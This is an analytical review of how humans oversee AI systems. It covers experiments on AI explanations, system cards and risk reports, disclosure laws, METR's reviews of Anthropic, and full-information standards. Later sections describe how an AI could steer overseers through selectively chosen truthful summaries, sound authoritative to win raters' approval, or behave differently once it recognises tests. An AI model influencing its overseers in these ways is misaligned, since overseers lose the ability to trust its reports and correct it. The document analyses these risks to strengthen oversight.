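Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people shown the AI explanation accepted far too many answers and caught fewer errors than either of the other groups. Showing passages from the article saved time without this problem. The full text may still be safer for answers that draw on several parts of the article, because a few passages can leave out something important.

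The test was somewhat unfair to AI explanations. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, but participants believed that a second AI was checking whether the answer was correct. Although the model sometimes pointed out the error anyway, one instructed to look for mistakes might have been more useful.

### Where explanations helped

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried giving people arguments on both sides. High school graduates judged AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and 25 people saw each format.

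| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, a simple measure of that ability, was just as large when people saw the full reasoning. People did accept the fewest wrong answers when they saw the arguments for and against, which matters most when a missed error would do serious harm. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, though, so differences of a few points could easily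 be due to chance.

Experiments with opposing advisers also suggest that judges do better when they hear both sides. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers before a judge, while in a consultancy the judge hears only one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which summarises several of these experiments, judges were less accurate than in debates when they heard a single consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the advisers were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

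A better layout can also help people check a model's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 university students check solutions to school maths problems. Students who read the reasoning as plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, and those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% correctly. Nine out of ten solutions contained a mistake, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Students with the diagram also identified the faulty step more often, 85.2% of the time compared with 66.1% for those with the text. This result is more convincing because students could not have achieved it by rejecting everything.

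Layout also helped people find information in agent logs. In *AgentGUI* (2026), a new display raised the accuracy of eight people answering specific questions about the logs from 80% to 93%. An overseer, however, may have to notice an error that nobody has asked about.

Most of these tasks were short, and people had the material they needed in front of them. The maths students could see the whole problem and every step of the solution, and people checking facts about animals could compare each answer with the article's words. The most helpful formats also directed people to the evidence or gave them a reason to doubt the answer, not only reasons to accept it.

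Agent logs often lack information an overseer needs. In one case, an aquarium's youth price was missing from the log because the agent had never found it. A clearer display can show that the agent guessed the price, but the overseer still has to look it up.

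## System cards and risk reports on AI models

An agent's log covers one task, but someone deciding whether a company should release a new AI model needs to know how it behaves across millions, and usually has to rely on the developer's own report. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It typically includes scores on standard tests, results of attempts to make the model help with hacking or weapons, checks for deception, and the developer's reasons for thinking its safeguards are good enough. A risk report covers similar ground, but makes a single argument about the risks from all of a company's models, sometimes including unreleased ones.

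The same document has to serve regulators, business customers, outside researchers, journalists and the company's own executives. A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot and an official worried about biological weapons need very different facts from it.

### Who requires the reports

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers of the most powerful ones can meet them. Before a signatory puts such a model on the European market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. Signatories need to publish a summary only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

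California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives the public a larger role. As enacted, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model (one of the most powerful kind). The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

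The newest American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before those standards exist.

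Each of the three arrangements relies on a different reader. EU officials can ask a developer for more information, while a California voter gets only what the developer publishes. An auditor may see far more than either, but the company that hires the auditor has an interest in the result.

### Hundreds of pages

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes unusually long reports. The estimated reading times in the table are based on 300 words a page and the average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute.

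| Document | Pages | Estimated reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (April 2025) | 6 | 8 minutes |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (March 2023) | 60 | 1.3 hours |
| Anthropic's risk report (August 2026) | 186 | 3.9 hours |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 244 | 5.1 hours |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 319 | 6.7 hours |

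At 300 words a page, the longest card's 319 pages contain 95,700 words, which would take about 402 minutes (6.7 hours) to read at 238 words a minute. The number of words per page is a guess, because charts and tables fill much of the space. At 250 words a page the card would take 5.6 hours, and at 400 it would take 8.9. Technical text takes longer to read than ordinary prose, so these figures are probably too low for anyone who wants to follow the argument. The Google and OpenAI documents are older and describe less capable models, so they don't show how long those companies' reports are now.

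The June card is about as long as the annual and quarterly reports that an American public company files each year. Stock analysts read that much for each of several companies, so an official whose job is to oversee AI developers could read these reports too. A legislator or journalist with many other subjects to cover probably could not. For specialists, the greater danger may be missing an important change of a few words in a long and mostly familiar document, the problem investors faced with Baxter's annual report.

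The reports would be harder to cut than their length suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews such documents in detail, complains about having another 186 pages to read, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he also considers almost all of the material new and credits Anthropic with revealing problems that it did not have to disclose. AI policy researchers told TechCrunch at the time that Google's six-page card, by contrast, was too sparse to show what risks the model might pose.

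### A short card against a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a shorter format. The researchers designed a card that presents an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data in short phrases and simple charts, with a coloured bar for the system's risk level under EU law. They compared it with a conventional impact assessment report that covered the same topics at greater length.

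The 235 participants were software developers, compliance experts and members of the public. Each saw a card for one imaginary supermarket system and a report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. After reading each document, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing the system.

| Participants | Time with report | Time with card | Email quality with report (out of 5) | Email quality with card (out of 5) | Preferred the card |
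|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| 65 compliance experts | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| 105 members of the public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

With the card, each group took about a fifth less time and wrote emails that scored at least a full point higher. Members of the public with the card even wrote better emails than compliance experts with the report.

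However, the quality score did not measure whether participants made the right decision, since they could recommend or reject either system and neither choice was wrong. An email scored highest if it was specific to the system, made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card had almost the same headings, so a participant could score well by taking one point from each section.

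Two of the paper's authors rated the emails without knowing which document each participant had used, although they may sometimes have recognised the card's phrases. A more serious limitation is that the report mostly contained the same information as the card in more words, so the experiment could not show what readers lose when a card leaves out something important. That was the main concern about the short consent form in the stroke experiment. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture".

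The report was also far shorter than a system card, since participants took less than ten minutes on average to read it and write the email. A card that saves two minutes on a short report might save hours on a 319-page one, but it would have to leave out far more.

### What evaluators and policy staff need

Test scores take up much of a typical system card and are often hard to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on a test called MATH. MATH is a family of tests, and the score comes from advanced problems in a version called MATH-500. A reader who sees only "0.994 on MATH" could easily compare it with another model's score on different questions.

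Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on how to report AI tests, then interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff from nine organisations. They asked which details people needed, which were merely useful, and how this varied by job. Ten of the 12 discussed how a single score can hide the structure of a test. The resulting website links each score to the exact test behind it and has separate displays for researchers and policy readers.

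The team also used the site to check whether about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models included the settings needed to repeat each test, such as the instructions given to the model and the amount of randomness allowed in its answers. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the site does not draw on, but a reader would still have to find them.

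Independent confirmation was just as rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. An overseer who reads a single score in a system card therefore has good reason to ask who else has run the test.

These findings reveal gaps in the evidence, but the interviews cannot show whether filling them would improve decisions. People sometimes misjudge what information will help them, as did the patients who wanted to hear about every side effect. Bogucka and colleagues measured performance, but on supermarket systems that most people can judge from everyday experience. Neither project tested whether readers can tell a sound argument about catastrophic risk from a weak one, or whether a better card would help a regulator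 make fewer mistakes about releasing a frontier model.

### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Even a clear and complete report may not achieve what lawmakers want. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies in laws that require developers to disclose what data they used to train their models. Co-author Daniel Ho also studied restaurant hygiene grades.

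The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a general summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. This might help someone avoid models trained on personal data, but a photographer can't use it to find out whether a company used her pictures. She would need to search the data itself, and according to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires developers to offer a way to do that.

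The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what companies do. California's AB 2013 does not assign an agency to enforce it, and the state would probably have to use another law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer who admits to training on copyrighted books could face a much more expensive lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to break the disclosure law than to obey it. Officials also need a way to check what companies tell them. When the FDA tested a random sample of American foods in 1994, 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the agency later stopped doing random checks.

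The impact gap remains even if companies disclose the right facts accurately. Readers must also understand the disclosure, have a real alternative, and respond in a way that pushes companies in the intended direction. If every good model was trained on much the same web pages, a customer who objects to that has no good model to switch to. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. After American law required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out.

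Shen and colleagues support these points with legal analysis and examples from other fields, not experiments on AI disclosures, and they do not discuss risk reports. But the first two gaps apply to risk reports fairly directly. SB 53 asks for summaries of risk assessments, but an outsider who wants to know whether a risk is acceptable may need the underlying results. Its maximum penalty is 400 times AB 2013's, but only 0.2% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which a developer counts as large. The state also has to discover a misleading omission before it can punish one.

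The impact gap may be smaller for an overseer who can stop a release, because that overseer does not have to wait for customers to react. For readers without that power, Shen and colleagues recommend having intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits interpret complicated disclosures. Anthropic's recent dealings with one nonprofit show that an intermediary can add a lot but may also have to withhold a lot.

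### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about risk. In 2026 it repeatedly examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps build its successors, models may improve faster than the people who oversee them can react.

Anthropic covered this question in a February risk report. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people used the company's models, which METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The fault was in the report's reasoning, so a better layout would not have fixed it.

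Anthropic published its next risk report in August. News coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported its main message, that AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this version put the central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

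The public wording was not false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, so readers who had only the public wording could not have learned either, however carefully they read. Disclosure failed here at its first step, when the discloser decides what to supply.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold for faster AI research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in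 current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have mattered, but does not prove it.

### What METR saw and what readers saw

On the same day as its review, METR published a longer study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

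Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was an index that combines many test scores. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

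Readers cannot easily choose between these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

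Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who cannot see that evidence have no good way to judge how much it strengthens the case.

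METR's other reviews that autumn had different terms. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and Anthropic printed a summary in the model's system card. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

| METR's review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
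|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Tests on five difficult tasks over ten business days, with other evidence | Could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions |
| Research speed, November | Eleven weeks of access to data and staff | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

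Of the three reviews, the one with the most access was also the one whose evidence readers could check least. Three reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible because the most informative evidence about a company's research is often what its competitors would most like to know. An intermediary who promises confidentiality can therefore learn more, but the public has to take more of the findings on trust.

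METR took some steps to earn that trust. It accepted no payment for the study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also reported that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. Still, METR needs companies to invite it back, and it admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities.

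Each further summary loses more detail. AP (2026) summarised the study as finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This summary is fair, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range of uncertainty.

### A long proof and a short statement

Machine-checked proofs let readers trust a long mathematical argument without reading it or relying on the judgement of someone who has. The author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Readers still have to understand the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. They must also trust the checking program, but its core is small enough for experts to inspect, and it works the same way for every proof.

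The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how formal verification can replace checking a long argument by hand. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than π/√18, or about 74%, of space. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. A leading journal appointed 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not verify all of the calculations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in formal languages, and checking programs confirmed it in 2014. The original text was about as long as the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but readers who understand the statement of the conjecture can now rely on it without checking the proof themselves.

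The statement still needs careful reading, because a program will verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers belong to a type without negative values, so a familiar formula may mean something slightly different from what the reader assumes. But checking a page of definitions for such differences is much easier than checking 250 pages of argument.

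Most safety claims cannot be checked this way, because they are not deductions from agreed definitions. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment roughly means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. No one has a formal definition of such misalignment that a program could apply to a neural network. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If someone wrote the eight claims precisely enough, a program could confirm that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they are true.

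Tests also leave more room for error than a proof, even when a model passes all of them. Suppose a model completes *n* independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model that passes all of 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If people then gave it a million similar requests a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

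Programs can still check some parts of a safety case. They can recalculate a score from a model's recorded answers, or repeat a test if the developer publishes the settings. Shen and colleagues also recommend research on cryptographic methods that could let a developer prove facts about its training data without revealing the data. If similar methods worked for other company secrets, people would not have to trust an intermediary like METR as much.

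Developers have also begun to use AI to review the argument as a whole. Anthropic's August report includes about two pages of comments by Claude on the company's assessment of misalignment. These comments are judgements that may be wrong, whereas a proof checker applies fixed rules that experts can inspect. They also bear on Claude's own trustworthiness. An overseer who relies on them therefore has to evaluate Claude as well as the report.

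## Full-information standards for AI influence on overseers

An AI that summarises or comments on the evidence about itself influences the overseer who has to approve it. The full-information standard judges this influence by whether the overseer would accept it if they had all the relevant facts. The standard can be read procedurally, as requiring the AI to supply every relevant fact before the overseer decides. It can also be read hypothetically, as a test of what the overseer would decide if they understood every relevant fact, whatever the AI has told them.

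Suppose an AI recommends new appointment software to a hospital, and the change will lose some existing bookings. The AI mentions this on page 312 of a 400-page report, and the manager approves the change without noticing. The AI has met the procedural standard, but it fails the hypothetical one if the manager would have refused after understanding the loss. An AI that recommends good software without any explanation fails the procedural standard but meets the hypothetical one if an informed manager would have agreed.

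### Sources in alignment research

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have drawn on both ideas. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) describes an AI that helps people correct its mistakes, stay in control and "remain informed" about its behaviour. Helping people remain informed resembles the procedural reading, although Christiano does not require the AI to report every fact. His method is closer to the hypothetical reading, because the AI predicts, before acting, how the overseer would answer the question "how happy would you be if I did *a*?"

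How the question describes the action determines whether the predicted answer is informed. The hospital manager might be happy with "replace the booking software" but not with "replace the booking software and lose 40 bookings".

A commenter on Christiano's essay describes the hypothetical reading more fully. The commenter's ideal AI does what people would want if they knew everything relevant that it knows, and ignores wants it has created by deception. It has no direct reason to tell people anything, because it acts on what they would want, not what they currently say. The commenter is unsure whether this might encourage well-meant lies.

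Christiano has also written about the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer has to judge an AI that knows more than they do. For example, someone who wants an AI to make original art may reward a copy of a painting they have never seen. *Informed oversight*, an online article about the problem, points out that showing the overseer everything the AI took into account would not be enough, because the overseer would also have to understand something about how the AI thinks. Similarly, a security guard could watch every bit that crosses a computer network and not recognise an attack.

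*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on awareness. If people know that an AI is influencing them, the influence is persuasion when they meaningfully agree to it and coercion when they don't. Manipulation usually involves some concealment, but people may not know how an AI makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that an AI is involved, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which of these a person must know. They also warn that people can manipulate others with true statements, for example by telling someone about real, recent crashes to keep them off a plane.

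A definition proposed for EU law comes closest to combining the two readings. A June 2023 draft of the AI Act prohibited certain harmful techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to decide differently. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggested that an informed decision should require both accurate, sufficient information and "full comprehension" of it. Separating the supply of information from its comprehension is sensible, but full comprehension is too strict a test. Readers of the best consent form in the stroke experiment still got about a fifth of the questions wrong, so few would have passed.

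### Philosophers' fully informed selves

The hypothetical reading has older roots in theories of what is good for a person. People's actual desires are an unreliable guide to their good because people can be wrong about what they will get. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. Full-information accounts therefore define a person's good by what they would want if they knew what each option would be like. John Stuart Mill helped inspire these accounts, and later supporters include John Rawls and Peter Railton.

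In Railton's version, the fully informed self considers what the actual, less informed self should want. An overseer who knew all of an AI's faults might approve it because they could work around each one. The same overseer could still advise their actual self, who does not know the faults, to refuse.

Other philosophers doubt that a fully informed self makes sense. David Sobel himself raised several objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), before defending the use of informed desires in 2009. One objection is that comparing two very different lives may require having lived both, but living one first could change how the other seems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, responds in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that people who have lived a life do not always judge it correctly. For example, a heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea, but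 that is no reason for anyone else to take it.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. An ideal advisor who could fully appreciate every possible life might have to be so adaptable that they had no personality of their own, and so no basis for preferring one life to another. The person being advised may also not care what the advisor wants. For example, an advisor would need empathy to understand how the person's tactless remarks hurt their friends, but a person without empathy might be unmoved by the advisor's conclusion.

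Objections about comparing whole lives are weaker when an overseer is only deciding whether to approve one system. Rosati's point about caring is harder to dismiss. A minister who understood AI as well as its engineers do might also come to share their tolerance for risk, and the actual minister could reasonably ask why the better-informed minister's judgment should bind them. Full information also corrects only beliefs, so an overseer who cares little about the risks to other people may approve a dangerous system even when fully informed.

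Philosophers also disagree about why an informed verdict should have any authority. David Enoch, in an argument that Sobel sets out and rejects, compares informed desires to a watch with a charged battery. We charge the battery because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If the comparison holds, informed desires only help us find out what is good and do not make it good. Sobel replies that information matters because it lets people respond to an option as it really is. Similarly, to test carefully which ice cream someone likes best, we would cleanse their palate between flavours, without needing to know the right answer in advance.

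AI oversight involves both kinds of question. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not depend on the overseer, so better tests could replace the overseer's opinion. But deciding whether a model's benefits justify its remaining risks is partly a judgement that the overseer has authority to make, and no technical test can replace an informed verdict on that.

### Why full supply is not enough

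The argument against the procedural reading has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The relevant facts can exceed what an overseer is able to take in before deciding.
2. Beyond that point, supplying more facts may add no understanding, or may reduce it.
3. An overseer can therefore receive every relevant fact without understanding the ones that matter.
4. So full supply does not show that the overseer's approval was informed.

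The first premise is true of only some decisions. A specialist can read a 319-page system card in a working day or two, but nobody can read every log from an agent that completes thousands of tasks a day.

A calculation illustrates the second premise. Suppose a report contains 200 relevant findings, the overseer can absorb 100, and three of the findings together would change the decision. If the overseer absorbs a random half, the chance of taking in all three is about 1 in 8. If the AI adds 200 more relevant findings that would not change the decision, and the overseer still absorbs 100, the chance falls to about 1 in 65. Real readers do not choose at random, so headings and search tools would improve these odds.

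The experiments support the second premise only in its cautious form, that understanding may stop improving or decline as information is added. In the HIV trial, about 4,100 additional words in the consent form produced no detectable gain in understanding. Ten extra statements in the privacy-policy experiment made decisions worse, but the researchers had chosen statements that were irrelevant to the task, and a defender of the procedural reading could say that the AI need not supply those.

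An overseer usually cannot reach an informed verdict without facts that the AI has withheld, so disclosing the crucial ones may still be necessary. But full disclosure should not be treated as evidence that the overseer understood what was disclosed.

### A test with mortgage loans

The mortgage-broker experiment allows a direct test, because the informed verdict is clear. The two loans differed only in cost, so someone who understood everything about them would choose the cheaper one. When Lacko and Pappalardo asked people which loan they would choose, the results were as follows:

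| Form | Chose the cheaper loan without the broker's payment shown | Chose it with the payment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 94% | 65% |
| Revised layout, revised wording | 85% | 70% |
| Revised layout, FTC wording | 85% | 60% |

People who did not see the disclosure chose as an informed borrower would more often than those who did, by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The pattern was similar when the two loans cost the same, so an informed borrower would have had no reason to prefer either. About four in five people without the disclosure said either loan would do, compared with 25% to 30% of those who saw it.

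This result does not depend on the first premise, because one additional fact on a short form was enough to produce it. An AI could therefore steer an overseer while meeting the procedural standard. To steer borrowers toward the direct lender, it would only have to tell them truthfully about the broker's payment.

The forms already stated the total cost of each loan, which was all anyone needed to answer correctly. A defender of the procedural reading might still blame the mistakes on missing information, since even the fuller forms didn't say that a direct lender can also profit from a higher interest rate. Adding this might have reduced the bias against brokers. But if we treat every mistake as proof that a fact was missing, no result could ever count against the procedural reading, and the remedy would always be a longer form.

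The test covers only a choice between two fixed offers. Someone bargaining with a broker might benefit from knowing about the payment, even though it confused people in the test. Which facts help depends on the decision, so a general rule of disclosing fewer facts would be as mistaken as a rule of disclosing them all.

### Expertise, time and staff

Expertise surely lets professional overseers take in more information than mortgage shoppers can, but they can still only take in so much. Investors in public companies, many of them professionals, took months to react to changed wording in annual reports, and the technology workers who checked a web agent's answers accepted almost half of the wrong ones.

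Expertise in a subject may also not be the expertise needed to supervise an AI that works on it. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that AI agents need more than a human in the loop. A user who gives an agent a goal leaves it some choice in how to pursue it. The agent may alter data or delete files, and because it acts quickly across many systems, a small mistake can spread through later work. A biologist may know what a sound result looks like without knowing which files the agent changed to get it.

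More time and staff are a better answer, since METR learned far more in eleven weeks at Anthropic than any reader of the public report could. However, staff who divide the reading can miss a danger that is apparent only to someone who connects two facts. If ten people each read a tenth of a long record, and the two facts could be anywhere in it, the chance that the same person reads both is only about one in ten. If different people read them, they have to tell each other what they found, and each must decide what is worth passing on.

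The material to review can also grow faster than the staff. An office that doubles its reviewers gains nothing if agents start producing twice as many logs, unless it can safely ignore more of them. Extra capacity therefore weakens the argument for a particular decision, but someone still has to check that the reviewers understood what they read.

### Who chooses the facts in a summary

A well-meaning AI would pick out what mattered, as a good doctor does, rather than overwhelm its overseer with documents. Christiano's aim of keeping people informed seems to require this. The experiments give it some support, because people often did better with selected information than with everything. But if an AI writes the summary, it decides which facts the overseer sees.

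Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a system, five in its favour and five against, and a summary has room for three. Of the 120 possible summaries, ten contain only favourable facts and ten contain only unfavourable ones. All 120 are accurate, so checking a summary for accuracy would not reveal its bias. Someone would have to compare it with the omitted facts, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

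Christiano's partial answer is that judging whether a course of action misleads someone is much easier than devising a clever deception, so an AI capable of manipulation should also be able to predict that the overseer would object to it. This is plausible for deliberate deception, but Christiano acknowledges that a learned version of this ability could fail in unfamiliar situations.

An AI may also mislead people without planning to. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and Carroll and colleagues think this probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means. They mention the suggestion that models sound authoritative even when wrong because this impresses the people rating them. A model trained this way could learn to write reassuring summaries simply because overseers had liked them.

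Having someone else choose what overseers are told also has drawbacks. A developer wants its product approved, which gives it a reason to slant the summary. Overseers can list in advance what they want to know, but they will leave out dangers they have not imagined. An independent reviewer such as METR has less reason to slant the summary, but depends on the developer for access. Whoever selects the information still has influence under all of these arrangements, though abuse of that influence is easier to detect under some than others.

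### An overseer without limits

The hypothetical reading avoids the problem of capacity, because an imaginary overseer can understand any number of pages. But somebody still has to work out what that overseer would decide. Sobel mentions a common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to estimate what a person would choose if they were better informed. Suppose someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, believing it to be water. An AI that only predicted the person's choice would hand over the bleach. It could instead model how the person makes decisions, replace their mistaken beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again. The revised model would predict that the person chooses water.

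The bleach example is easy because everyone knows what the person values. In harder cases, the AI would have to separate a person's values from their beliefs, using evidence from decisions they made with limited knowledge and attention. An official who approves a risky system may think the risk is small or that it is worth taking. A full-information model should correct a mistaken belief about the size of the risk but preserve the official's judgment about whether it is worth taking. Yudkowsky admits that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy and that extracting coherent advice from it would not be trivial.

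Demski (2025), in *Legitimate Deliberation*, offers a mathematical way to express trust in someone better informed. Let *O*(*X*) be the overseer's probability that a claim *X* is true, and *I*(*X*) the probability that their informed self would give. The overseer endorses the informed self's opinion if:

*O*(*X* | *I*(*X*) = *p*) = *p*

An overseer who learned that their informed self put the probability at *p* would adopt *p* too, so their current probability should equal the average of what they expect to believe once informed. Suppose an overseer thinks a system is 60% likely to be safe and expects a good investigation to leave them at either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average of those is 60%. If they can tell beforehand that an AI's briefing will leave them at 80% whatever the truth, the AI is persuading them without informing them.

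Demski warns against building an AI to maximise endorsement, because it would probably find odd cases where people endorse things they shouldn't. He also notes that people do not trust their own later opinions unconditionally, for instance if they expect to be drunk or exhausted. An overseer at the end of a very long report may be exhausted, which would make their opinion less trustworthy.

A less ambitious version of the hypothetical reading is easier to apply. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to accounts based on everything there is to know, and that Rosati might accept one based on everything a person can know. For an overseer, the standard would then be the verdict they would reach after as much teaching, time and questioning as they could use. Researchers can estimate that verdict by giving real people those advantages.

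Deliberative polls provide a full-information standard for public policy. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, arrange small-group discussions, let them question competing experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four such polls to evaluate the influence of AI chatbots. In the study, 4,088 Americans gave their views on some of the polls' 65 proposals before and after a conversation with one of six leading models. Three quarters of the conversations were about the proposals and the rest were about travel.

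Conversations about the proposals tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while those about travel did not. This is some evidence that the chatbots were informing people rather than merely swaying them. But the match was imperfect, because deliberation in the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chatbots did not.

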